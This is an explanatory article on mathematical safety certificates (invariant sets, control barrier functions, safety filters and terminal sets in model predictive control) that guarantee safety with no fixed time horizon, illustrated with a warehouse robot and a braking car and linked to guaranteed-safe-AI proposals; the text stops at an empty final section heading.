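# Invariant-set and supermartingale certificates for safety guarantees without a fixed time horizon

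## What does a safety guarantee without an end date promise?

Invariant sets and supermartingales are mathematical tools for proving safety guarantees that hold however long a system runs. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its current value. It is useful when randomness means harm can't be ruled out but its probability can be limited. Control engineers use such proofs for robots, drones and vehicles, and some AI safety researchers want to extend them to AI systems in general. With either tool, the user checks a condition over a single step of operation, then applies a theorem to derive a guarantee about all later steps.

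Most safety figures look different. They come with a period or a distance attached, such as accidents per year or failures per million miles.

### Risk per step and risk in total

Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, independently of the others. If $p$ is the chance per step, the chance of at least one crash within $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. That is about 0.1% after 1,000 steps (100 seconds), 63% after a million steps (just under 28 hours), and 99.995% after ten million steps (less than twelve days). The controller is the same in all three cases, so the reported risk depends on the period chosen.

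The same arithmetic limits testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the chance of a failure-free test falls below 5% only at about three million miles. The inference also assumes that the roads stay as they were during the test. The paper notes that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them.

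In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the constant-risk model to data from Kwa and colleagues on how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. He found that a constant hazard rate (the same chance of failing in each further minute of task) fitted the decline in success on longer tasks well, giving each agent something like a radioactive half-life. On this model, an agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks reaches 80% only on tasks of about twenty minutes. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026 because later fits suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes this reading too. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, yields the same falling curve, because most attempts at hard tasks fail early and those that remain are mostly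 at easy tasks. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish the two explanations.

These data concern failed tasks, not harm, but they help show why a falling hazard is not enough for a guarantee without an end date. The later fits use a Weibull curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ below 1 means that the hazard declines. Estimates of $\kappa$ for state-of-the-art models run from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.6, an agent facing a task ten times as long as the one it completes half the time succeeds in about 6% of attempts, against 0.1% under a constant hazard. The chance of success still falls toward zero as tasks get longer. For a positive chance of surviving forever, the risks of all the steps must add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk starts at one in a million and halves at every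 step, the total never exceeds two in a million.

### Bounded, indefinite and infinite horizons

A horizon is the stretch of future that a plan or a guarantee covers. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agent Design Space*, sort planning agents by their horizon. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor with time for one test and one treatment. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that isn't fixed beforehand, like a traveller who plans only as far as the destination. An infinite-horizon planner expects to keep going forever.

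A bounded guarantee limits the probability of harm up to a stated step $T$ and doesn't cover step $T+1$. An indefinite guarantee has to hold up to a stopping point that nobody knows in advance and that may depend on events, such as the operator retiring the machine or the task finishing. The simplest way to get one is to prove a bound over infinite time, even if the machine won't run forever, because a bound on the probability that harm ever occurs also limits the probability that it occurs before the stopping point. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. When designers want safety for an indefinite period, the method is to look for a set in which the system can remain for all time.

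The other option is to keep a fixed period and renew the guarantee when it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues describe deployments that last a finite time, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk must again be added up across renewals, because a hundred renewals at 0.1% each allow a total risk of up to 10%.

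### One step, then all steps

A five-state model of a battery-powered warehouse robot is enough to show how the proof works. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that the model uses to predict the next step.

```
        leave          drive on        drive on        drive on
 DOCK --------> NEAR ---------> FAR ---------> LOW ---------> STRANDED
   ^                             |                            (stays)
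   |_________ turn back _________|
```

At DOCK the robot charges. At NEAR and FAR it is out in the warehouse with enough charge to return to DOCK. In LOW it is still moving but no longer has enough charge to return, and in STRANDED it blocks an aisle with a flat battery. The diagram is the *world model*, the mathematical description of how the next state depends on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state; this robot has a real choice only at FAR. The *safe set* is the set of acceptable states, here every state except STRANDED.

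Once the policy is in place, no free choices remain. Policy and world model together form the *closed-loop system*, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$, in which $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the world model. If the policy turns back at FAR, the robot circles through DOCK, NEAR and FAR. Call these three states $I$. The proof of safety needs three facts:

1. The robot starts in $I$.
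2. $I$ lies inside the safe set.
3. Every step from a state in $I$ lands in $I$.

The robot is in $I$ at step 0. If it is in $I$ at step $t$, then by the third fact it is in $I$ at step $t+1$. By induction it is in $I$ at every step, so by the second fact it is safe at every step. Verifying the third fact requires checking the same three arrows whether the robot runs for an hour or a decade.

Proving safety directly means reasoning about every possible trajectory. A *certificate* is a set or function that replaces this with conditions on single states and single steps. More elaborate methods apply the same idea when there are too many states to list. Wang and colleagues point out that the word "certificate" does not imply that the check takes little computation.

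If the policy is changed so that the robot drives on at FAR, the proof fails because no state can belong to an invariant set inside the safe set. LOW is excluded because it leads out of the safe set. FAR now leads to LOW, so it is excluded too, followed by NEAR and then DOCK. The robot strands itself four steps after leaving the dock. The set $I$ still has the weaker property of being a *control invariant set*, which means that in each of its states some available action keeps the robot inside $I$. Any policy that always picks such an action is safe.

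When there are disturbances, *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes the process of striking out states as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system safe and the disturbance tries to make it unsafe. The largest set that remains contains exactly the states from which the controller can keep the system safe whatever the disturbance does.

If a pallet blocks the way home from FAR once in a million attempts and the robot ends up in LOW, $I$ is no longer invariant. The risk compounds as it did for the controller above, and the robot eventually gets stranded with probability 1. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a general version of this result for systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and random disturbances that are independent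 from step to step and can take any value in a closed and bounded range. Some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a non-empty set that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. Without such a set, some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set from every state in it. The chance of leaving within a fixed number of steps then never drops below some positive lower bound, so over enough repetitions the system leaves with probability 1.

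So the probability of lasting safety can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if there is a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it enters. Suppose the robot has a sixth state, PARKED, that it never leaves, and the operator parks it after one return in a thousand. PARKED is then an invariant set, and the chance that the robot ever strands falls from 1 to about 0.1%, because it now has to strand before the operator parks it. Wu and colleagues build their certificates in the same way. They find a robust invariant set, then bound the chance of failing to reach it safely within a finite time.

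### A safe state with no safe future

In LOW, the system has not yet failed, but failure is unavoidable. An example with real dynamics is a car that is heading for a wall and can no longer stop or turn in time.

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the car is 20 metres from a wall and has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall at about 32 km/h after 1.4 seconds of full braking. Until then, its state remains in a safe set defined as "no collision". In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama named such states, from which every trajectory the system can follow eventually leads to a collision. LaValle's textbook treatment, *The region of inevitable collision*, notes that the region grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 metres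 per second the car needs 100 metres to stop.

The car can avoid hitting the wall indefinitely from exactly those states in which its distance $d$ to the wall is at least its stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$. These states form a control invariant set because the car can stay in the set by braking fully. Under full braking, $d$ and the stopping distance both shrink at rate $v$, so the margin between them stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts with a margin of zero stops at the wall without hitting it.

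A controller that checks only whether the next state is safe can therefore enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that if a controller merely stays out of the failure set, the constraint may later become impossible to satisfy. The controller has to check whether the next state is in the invariant set. The largest set of states from which failure can be avoided for all time is called the *viability kernel*.

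Authors use different terms for the same mathematics, which causes confusion. Wang and colleagues call the acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a set inside it where the system can remain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction. Under these definitions, the car 20 metres from the wall satisfies its constraints but is unsafe. The robot example uses "safe set" for all the acceptable states, so by its terms the car is in the safe set but outside every invariant set.

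A system can stay in an invariant set forever without doing anything useful. LaValle describes a car that cannot reverse and has entered a dead-end alley. The car is trapped, but it is not in the region of inevitable collision because it can stop and stay there. A useful invariant set also does not always exist. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, which deals with robots among moving obstacles, states that safety forever is not possible in general and achieves it in two special cases.

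### World model, specification, verifier

The robot proof had a diagram, a condition (never STRANDED) and a check. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same three parts for AI in general, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In their formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The world model may return a set of probability distributions for the next state, so it can represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability.

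"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, and levels 6 and 7 add coverage of every possible input in the limit of infinite running time. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Level 8 requires a formula for how much of the state space the verifier has covered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, such as a proof that it is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check.

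An invariant set with a complete proof reaches level 9, and the robot's three arrows reach level 10. A supermartingale certificate also belongs at level 9, with a bound above zero. Most certificates for realistic systems will not reach level 10, because the check involves far more cases than a person can read. Dalrymple and colleagues think this matters little for formal proofs, because people can inspect the small program that checks the proof instead of the proof itself. The certificates of Wu and colleagues fall short of level 9 on a strict reading, because they rest on a finite sample of disturbances and the claimed bound holds only with a stated confidence.

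For the most capable AI systems, all of this progress is theoretical. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

Every level is relative to the world model. If a forklift can crush the robot but the model contains no forklift, the proof remains valid even though the real robot can still be crushed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of harm, a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Whether anyone can write an adequate model for an AI agent acting in the open world is a separate and harder problem.

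Model error can also make a guarantee weaken over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote that if a policy provably meets its specification over $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, this probability is only 37% even with a perfect proof, the complement of the unproven controller's 63% chance of failure. The 37% is a lower bound, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, and it applies to errors that can arise afresh at every step. Doubt about a fixed fact does not accumulate in this way; for example, a one-in-a-million chance that the robot's battery has half the capacity on its label does not grow with the number of trips.

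Within the model, checking three arrows is enough to decide safety for all time. Can a one-step check still remove the need to choose a time period when the disturbances have no firm bound and the model is only approximate?

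## How does a control barrier function keep a system inside a safe set?

The proof for the warehouse robot needed only three arrows because the robot has five states. A car approaching a wall has infinitely many states, since its distance and speed can take any value. Both change continuously, so there is no next step to check. A *control barrier function* handles both difficulties by using a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative exactly on a chosen set. The controller can always limit how fast $h$ falls, so that the system never leaves the set. For the car, $h$ can be the distance that would be left after an emergency stop.

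### From Nagumo to barrier certificates

The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of states where $h(x)\ge 0$, with $h=0$ on its boundary, and let $\dot h$ be the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves. Then $\mathcal C$ is invariant if and only if $\dot h\ge 0$ at every point of the boundary. A system that moves continuously can leave only by crossing the boundary, and it can't cross where $h$ isn't falling. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) recounts that other mathematicians independently rediscovered the result around 1970.

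The theorem also requires the gradient of $h$ (its slope in each direction) to be nonzero on the boundary. Suppose a point moves left along a line at speed 1, and the set is $x\ge 0$. With $h=x^3$, the rate $\dot h=-3x^2$ is zero at the boundary, so the condition on $\dot h$ holds, but the point still leaves the set.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) presents a method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car that changes gear. Their *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and never increasing where $B=0$. In effect, $B$ is $h$ with the sign reversed. By their theorem, if such a function exists, no trajectory from a starting state reaches an unsafe one, so safety can be proved without computing trajectories.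 As stated, the theorem omits the requirement on the gradient, and the moving point with $B=-x^3$ is a counterexample.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a stricter version in which $B$ may not increase anywhere. The counterexample doesn't affect this version, and its certificates are easier to compute because any weighted average of two is also a certificate. A computer can therefore search for one by convex optimisation, for which reliable algorithms exist.

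The stricter version is much too strict for control, because it makes every level set of $h$ a barrier. A system that has reached $h=10$ may never return to $h=9$, although 9 is also safe. Take a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$. Its margin is $h=d-v^2/(2a)$, the distance minus the stopping distance. If the car brakes at rate $b$, then

$$\dot h=-v+\frac{v}{a}\,b .$$

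For $\dot h\ge 0$ the car needs $b=a$, so it would have to brake fully whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first definition of a control barrier function still had this restriction.

### The modern condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, worked out a condition that applies throughout the set but lets $h$ fall, more and more slowly as the system nears the boundary. The world model has the form

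$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u ,$$

where $x$ is the state and $\dot x$ its rate of change. The action $u$ comes from the set $U$ of actions that the machine can perform. The term $f(x)$ is the motion without any action, and $g(x)$ is the effect of each unit of action. For the car, the state is the pair $(d,v)$ and the action is the braking $b$. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $b$.

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, for every state $x$ in a region containing $\mathcal C$,

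$$\sup_{u\in U}\big[L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u\big]\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

- $L_f h$ is the gradient of $h$ multiplied by $f$, the rate at which $h$ changes without any action. For the car it is $-v$.
- $L_g h$ is the gradient multiplied by $g$, the change in that rate per unit of action. For the car it is $v/a$. The whole bracket is $\dot h$.
- The supremum, $\sup$, is the highest value that the available actions can achieve or approach. In practice the condition requires one suitable action in each state, and the others may be dangerous.
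- $\alpha$ is an *extended class-$\mathcal K$ function*: continuous, strictly increasing, zero at zero, and defined for negative numbers too. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$ with a positive constant $\lambda$.

Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality. On the boundary $h=0$, so $\alpha(h)=0$ and $\dot h\ge 0$, which is Nagumo's condition. With $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$ there is also a more direct argument. The margin can lose at most a fraction $\lambda$ of itself per unit of time, so

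$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ h(x(0))\,e^{-\lambda t} .$$

The right-hand side shrinks forever without reaching zero.

This reasoning assumes that the controller's output is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state can't cause a disproportionate change in the action. It also assumes that the motion exists for all time. In some models the state goes to infinity within a finite time, and the 2016 paper notes that a barrier function doesn't rule this out. If it happens, the guarantee covers only the time before it. It can't happen if the safe set is closed and bounded.

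The condition is also necessary when $\mathcal C$ is closed and bounded and the gradient of $h$ doesn't vanish on its boundary. In that case, if some controller keeps the system in $\mathcal C$ forever, then $h$ satisfies the condition on $\mathcal C$ for some $\alpha$. This can fail for unbounded sets. Ames and colleagues give an example in which $\dot h=1$ everywhere on the boundary, so the set is invariant, but just inside the boundary $\dot h$ takes arbitrarily large negative values, so no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

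Outside $\mathcal C$, $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive. If the condition also holds there, $h$ has to rise and the system moves back toward the set. The 2019 overview treats this as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors push real machines out of the set. The car can't recover this way, since the condition requires more braking than the car has once the margin is negative.

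Many digital controllers use a world model with separate time steps, and the condition then becomes

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1 .$$

By induction $h(x_t)\ge(1-\gamma)^t h(x_0)$, so a system that starts with $h\ge 0$ keeps $h\ge 0$ at every step. With $\gamma=1$, the condition requires only that the next state lie in the set, as for the warehouse robot. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the condition approaches the old rule that $h$ may never decrease.

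### The safety filter

The condition permits a range of actions, so it can be added to a controller that somebody designed for another purpose. A *safety filter* takes the action $u_0$ that this controller proposes and solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The solution is the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The constraint is linear in $u$, so the problem is a quadratic program if any limits on the action are also linear. Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. Xu and colleagues give an explicit formula for the solution when there is a single constraint and no limits on the action.

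At $d=50$ m and $v=20$ m/s, with maximum braking of $a=5$ m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so $h=10$ m. With $\alpha(h)=h$ ($\lambda=1$ per second), the constraint is $-20+4b\ge -10$, which means $b\ge 2.5$ m/s². If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s², but it leaves braking of 3 m/s² unchanged.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter steps in. The following values are for a speed of 20 m/s.

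| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Required braking if $h$ may never fall | Required with $\alpha(h)=h$ | Required with $\alpha(h)=2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 5 m/s² | none | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | none | none |
| 50 m | 10 m | 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 45 m | 5 m | 5 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

All three rules protect the same set. A steeper $\alpha$ leaves the driver alone for longer and then brakes harder.

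The proof doesn't depend on how the original controller works, as long as the filtered action varies smoothly enough with the state. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), for example, the original controller smooths the flow of mixed traffic but may drive unsafely, and the filter corrects its unsafe actions.

A designer can also put the performance goal into the same optimisation as a soft constraint, which the controller may violate with a penalty, and keep safety as a hard constraint. Ames and colleagues simulated adaptive cruise control this way in 2016. The car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a leader driving at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s. It held the target speed while the gap was large enough, then slowed to the leader's speed.

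### When the action has no immediate effect

Although the aim is to avoid the wall, $h=d$ is a poor choice because its derivative, $-v$, doesn't contain the braking. Braking changes the speed at once and the distance only later. So $L_g h=0$, and the condition reduces to $v\le\alpha(d)$, which is true or false whatever the controller does. With $\alpha(h)=h$, a car at 20 m/s violates it 19 m from the wall, and no action can restore it at that instant.

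The number of times a designer must differentiate $h$ before the action appears is its *relative degree*. For $h=d$ it is two. *High-order* control barrier functions solve the problem by introducing an intermediate function,

$$\psi_1=\dot h+p_1h=p_1d-v ,$$

with a positive constant $p_1$. If $\psi_1$ stays nonnegative, then $\dot h\ge -p_1h$ and the car never reaches the wall. Braking does appear in the derivative of $\psi_1$, so the filter can enforce $\dot\psi_1\ge -p_2\psi_1$, which works out as

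$$b\ \ge\ (p_1+p_2)\,v-p_1p_2\,d .$$

The car must start with both $h$ and $\psi_1$ nonnegative. *Exponential* control barrier functions, which the 2019 overview describes, are the version with constant multipliers like $p_1$ and $p_2$, which the designer chooses to suit the starting state.

The overview applies control barrier functions to a simulated two-legged robot that walks on stepping stones. The foot only has to be on a stone at the end of a step, but a barrier function needs a condition that holds at every moment. So the designers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another throughout the step. The region between the circles narrows toward the stone and guides the foot onto it.

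This construction does not account for the brakes' limits. With $p_1=p_2=1$, a car at 20 m/s and 20 m from the wall is still in the permitted set, but the filter requires braking of 20 m/s². To keep braking within 5 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s, $p_1$ can be at most 0.25. At 20 m/s, the car must then be at least 80 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. Replacing $p_1d$ with $\sqrt{2ad}$ removes this extra distance, because $v\le\sqrt{2ad}$ is the same condition as $d\ge v^2/(2a)$. The braking car's stopping-distance function is therefore a high-order construction that uses this square-root curve, which needs separate treatment at $d=0$ because its slope is infinite there.

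### Limits, conflicts and delays

Actuator limits matter even when the action appears in the first derivative of $h$. In the 2016 cruise-control simulation, $h$ was the gap to the leader minus the distance the car would travel in 1.8 seconds at its current speed. This is a valid control barrier function if the wheels can produce unlimited force. The simulated car kept its gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. Ames and colleagues then built the limits into a new $h$, so that from every state in the set the car could keep the gap without exceeding the braking limit. Their lane-keeping function has the same form as the braking car's. It is the remaining distance to the edge of the lane minus $\dot y^2/(2a_{\max})$, where $\dot y$ is the sideways speed and $a_{\max}$ is the maximum permitted sideways acceleration.

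Two barrier functions can each be valid and still conflict. If the gap ahead requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² and a truck close behind permits at most 2 m/s², no action satisfies both constraints and the quadratic program has no solution. Softening one constraint restores a solution but gives up the guarantee for that constraint. To keep both guarantees, the designer must find a smaller set in which the two constraints are always compatible, and prove that this set is control invariant. Even when a solution always exists, the added limits may make the action jump as the state changes. The 2016 paper acknowledges that its proof of Lipschitz continuity doesn't cover the program with limits on the action.

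Delay between updates causes a different failure. The proof assumes that the inequality holds at every instant, but a digital controller computes an action and holds it until the next update. Suppose the car is 76 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so $h=36$, and the driver accelerates at 4 m/s², the most the filter permits with $\alpha(h)=h$. If the next update comes a second later, the car is 54 m from the wall at 24 m/s and needs 57.6 m to stop. It can no longer avoid a collision, although the inequality held when the controller checked it.

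Updating ten times a second would prevent this, because the margin would still be about 32 m at the next check. To keep the guarantee in general, a designer can bound how far $h$ can fall between updates and add that amount to the constraint, or apply the discrete-time condition to an accurate prediction of the next state. With the second method, the designer still has to check that the system stays safe between steps. Researchers are still studying the problem, for example in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025).

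### Bounded disturbances

A safety proof that is valid for an exact model can fail badly under a small error. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example $\dot x=-x+x^2u$, where the state must stay at or below 2. Doing nothing ($u=0$) is safe because $x$ always moves toward zero. But if a constant disturbance adds 1 to the action, then at $x=2$ the state rises at rate 2 and keeps rising without limit.

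One remedy is a controller that pushes back harder as the state grows, here $u=-x^2$, together with a weaker guarantee called *input-to-state safety*. Under this guarantee, a somewhat larger set stays invariant, and its size depends on the largest disturbance $\bar d$. In the example, the larger set is $x\le 2+\bar d^2/4$, so the limit is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This limit is conservative, since the new controller already pushes the state down at rate 14 at $x=2$. The guarantee has no time limit. If the state must not exceed the original limit of 2, the designer can aim for a smaller set, so that the enlarged set still fits inside the original one.

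The other approach is to require the original set to be invariant under every disturbance in a known range. Chai and Sanfelice (2020) develop this in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* for systems with both continuous motion and jumps. One of their examples is a ball that must keep bouncing to a height within a given range, although the controller doesn't know exactly how much energy each bounce loses. For the braking car, the simplest version is to assume the weakest possible braking. If a slope can reduce the braking from 5 to 4.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 m to 44.4 m, and the margin at 50 m falls from 10 m to 5.6 m.

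Worst-case designs become harder to build when the relative degree is above one. For example, a gust that changes how fast a gap closes appears in the gap's first derivative. The controller's action appears only in the second derivative, which also contains the gust's rate of change, and that rate may not exist if the gust is abrupt. In *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) replace the disturbance at each stage with a smooth worst-case bound, based on its largest possible size, and differentiate the bound instead.

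A second variant in the same paper doesn't require the designer to know the size of the disturbance. It replaces the known bound with a term that grows without limit as the state nears the edge of the set. The disturbance must still be bounded, and the actuators must be strong enough to deliver the growing correction. Under these conditions, a one-step check can cover an approximate model for all time, with the model's error treated as the disturbance. Unbounded random noise requires another kind of certificate, such as the one in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

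### Finding a valid function

This assumes that the designer already has a valid $h$. Prajna and Jadbabaie concede that certificates are generally hard to construct and that even a proposed one is hard to check. The main difficulty is finding a control invariant set. Once a designer knows one that is closed and bounded, and a controller that keeps the system in it, any smooth function that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside can serve as $h$, provided its gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary. Any such set inside the safe set must lie within the viability kernel, the largest set from which the controller can avoid failure forever.

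For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives the viability kernel exactly. Few systems have such a formula, and even when one exists, a designer may prefer something simpler. For cruise control behind a leader whose speed varies, the 2016 paper derives two functions. One gives the largest possible set if rolling resistance is ignored, and the other is much simpler but covers only part of that set.

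The 2019 overview gives a more general way to construct $h$. The designer picks a fixed emergency manoeuvre and a measure $\rho$ of how far a state is from violating the safety requirement. Then $h(x)$ is the lowest value $\rho$ takes if the system starts at $x$ and performs the manoeuvre from then on. If $\rho$ is the distance to the wall and the manoeuvre is full braking, the lowest value is $d-v^2/(2a)$, which is the function for the braking car. The resulting set depends on the manoeuvre, because a car with room to swerve may be safe at distances too short to stop in.

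*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* removes this dependence by using the best possible manoeuvre from every state:

$$V(x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ \rho(x(t)) ,$$

where $u(\cdot)$ is a whole course of action over time. When a best manoeuvre exists, the states with $V\ge 0$ form the viability kernel. Following that manoeuvre never lowers $V$, so wherever $V$ is differentiable inside the kernel it satisfies the control barrier condition with any $\alpha$. An action that keeps the margin from falling is always available there, like full braking for the car, and $\alpha$ spares the filter from insisting on it.

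The drawback is that $V$ is hard to compute for systems with many variables. It solves a partial differential equation, and standard methods solve that equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable car needs 10,000 points, and the five-variable robot model that the 2019 overview uses for cruise control and lane keeping would need 10 billion.

An alternative that takes less computation is to simulate the emergency manoeuvre from the current state while the machine is running. Ames and colleagues note that the filter also needs the gradient of $h$, which takes more and more computation to approximate as the number of variables grows. The simulation also has to end at some point. For the braking car, it can end once the car is stationary, because a stationary car can stay where it is. If it ends while the car is still moving, it could miss a collision with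 the wall a second later.

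## How can a planner that looks only a few steps ahead stay safe indefinitely?

A planning controller, like a simulated emergency stop, looks only a limited time ahead. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller computes the best sequence of actions for the next $N$ steps, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Chen and Allgower (1998) trace the method to the late 1970s, when engineers began using computers to control industrial processes with many interacting variables and firm limits. Each plan covers only $N$ steps, so on its own it can support a safety guarantee only for that period.

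### A safe plan that leads to a crash

The braking car from the earlier example can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its planner chooses one level of braking for each second. The car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the planner checks for collisions two seconds ahead. A plan to hold that speed passes the check because the car would still be 10 m from the wall after two seconds. But after one second the car has 30 m left and needs 40 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

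Even then the check passes. Under full braking the car covers exactly 30 m in two seconds, so it avoids a collision until the horizon ends, when it reaches the wall at 10 m/s. The check first fails a second later, when the car is 12.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s and every two-second plan ends in a crash. Immediate full braking at 50 m would have stopped the car with 10 m to spare.

A planner with an infinite horizon would not make this mistake, but Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) explain in *Model Predictive Control* that its problem is generally too hard to solve during operation, because the controller would have to optimise over unlimited time, usually with a cost function that isn't convex. They keep the finite plan and add a condition on where it ends.

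### The terminal set

The plan must end in a *terminal set* $X_f$, an invariant set inside the safe set. A simple *local control law* $\kappa_f$ keeps the system there. If $S$ is the safe set and $U$ the set of available actions, the planner solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_k\in S,\qquad u_k\in U,\qquad x_N\in X_f ,$$

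where $x_0$ is the current state. The stage cost $\ell$ measures how undesirable each state and action is, for example how far the car is from its target speed. The terminal cost $V_f$ estimates the cost of everything after the plan ends. For safety, the terminal set and its law must satisfy

$$\kappa_f(x)\in U\quad\text{and}\quad f(x,\kappa_f(x))\in X_f\qquad\text{for every } x\in X_f .$$

For the car, $X_f$ can be the set of states in which it has stopped before the wall, and $\kappa_f$ can be "stay stopped". *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) gave the standard account of such terminal conditions, which many earlier designs had used in different forms.

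### Why the next plan always exists

A planner is *recursively feasible* if having an admissible plan now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. With a terminal set, the proof takes four steps:

1. At time $t$ the planner has an admissible plan $u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$, which leads through the states $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and ends with $x_N\in X_f$.
2. The controller carries out $u_0$. If the world model is exact, the system is now in $x_1$.
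3. Drop $u_0$ and append the local law's action. This gives the candidate plan $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1},\kappa_f(x_N)$.
4. The candidate passes through $x_1,\dots,x_N$, which are all safe, and then reaches $f(x_N,\kappa_f(x_N))$, which lies in $X_f$. All its actions are available, so it is an admissible plan at time $t+1$.

By induction, one admissible plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe indefinitely. The controller may find a better plan than the candidate, but if its computation doesn't finish in time, it can carry out the candidate.

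The proof also works if the chosen action jumps when the state changes slightly, a case that the continuous-time proof for barrier functions excludes. Such jumps are sometimes unavoidable. Rawlings and colleagues give a two-variable system for which every control law that brings all states to the target is discontinuous.

Let $X_N$ be the set of states from which an admissible $N$-step plan exists. The proof shows that $X_N$ is invariant under the planner, so $X_N$ is the certificate. The controller doesn't need an explicit description of $X_N$, because it tests whether the current state is in the set by searching for a plan.

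### What the horizon still decides

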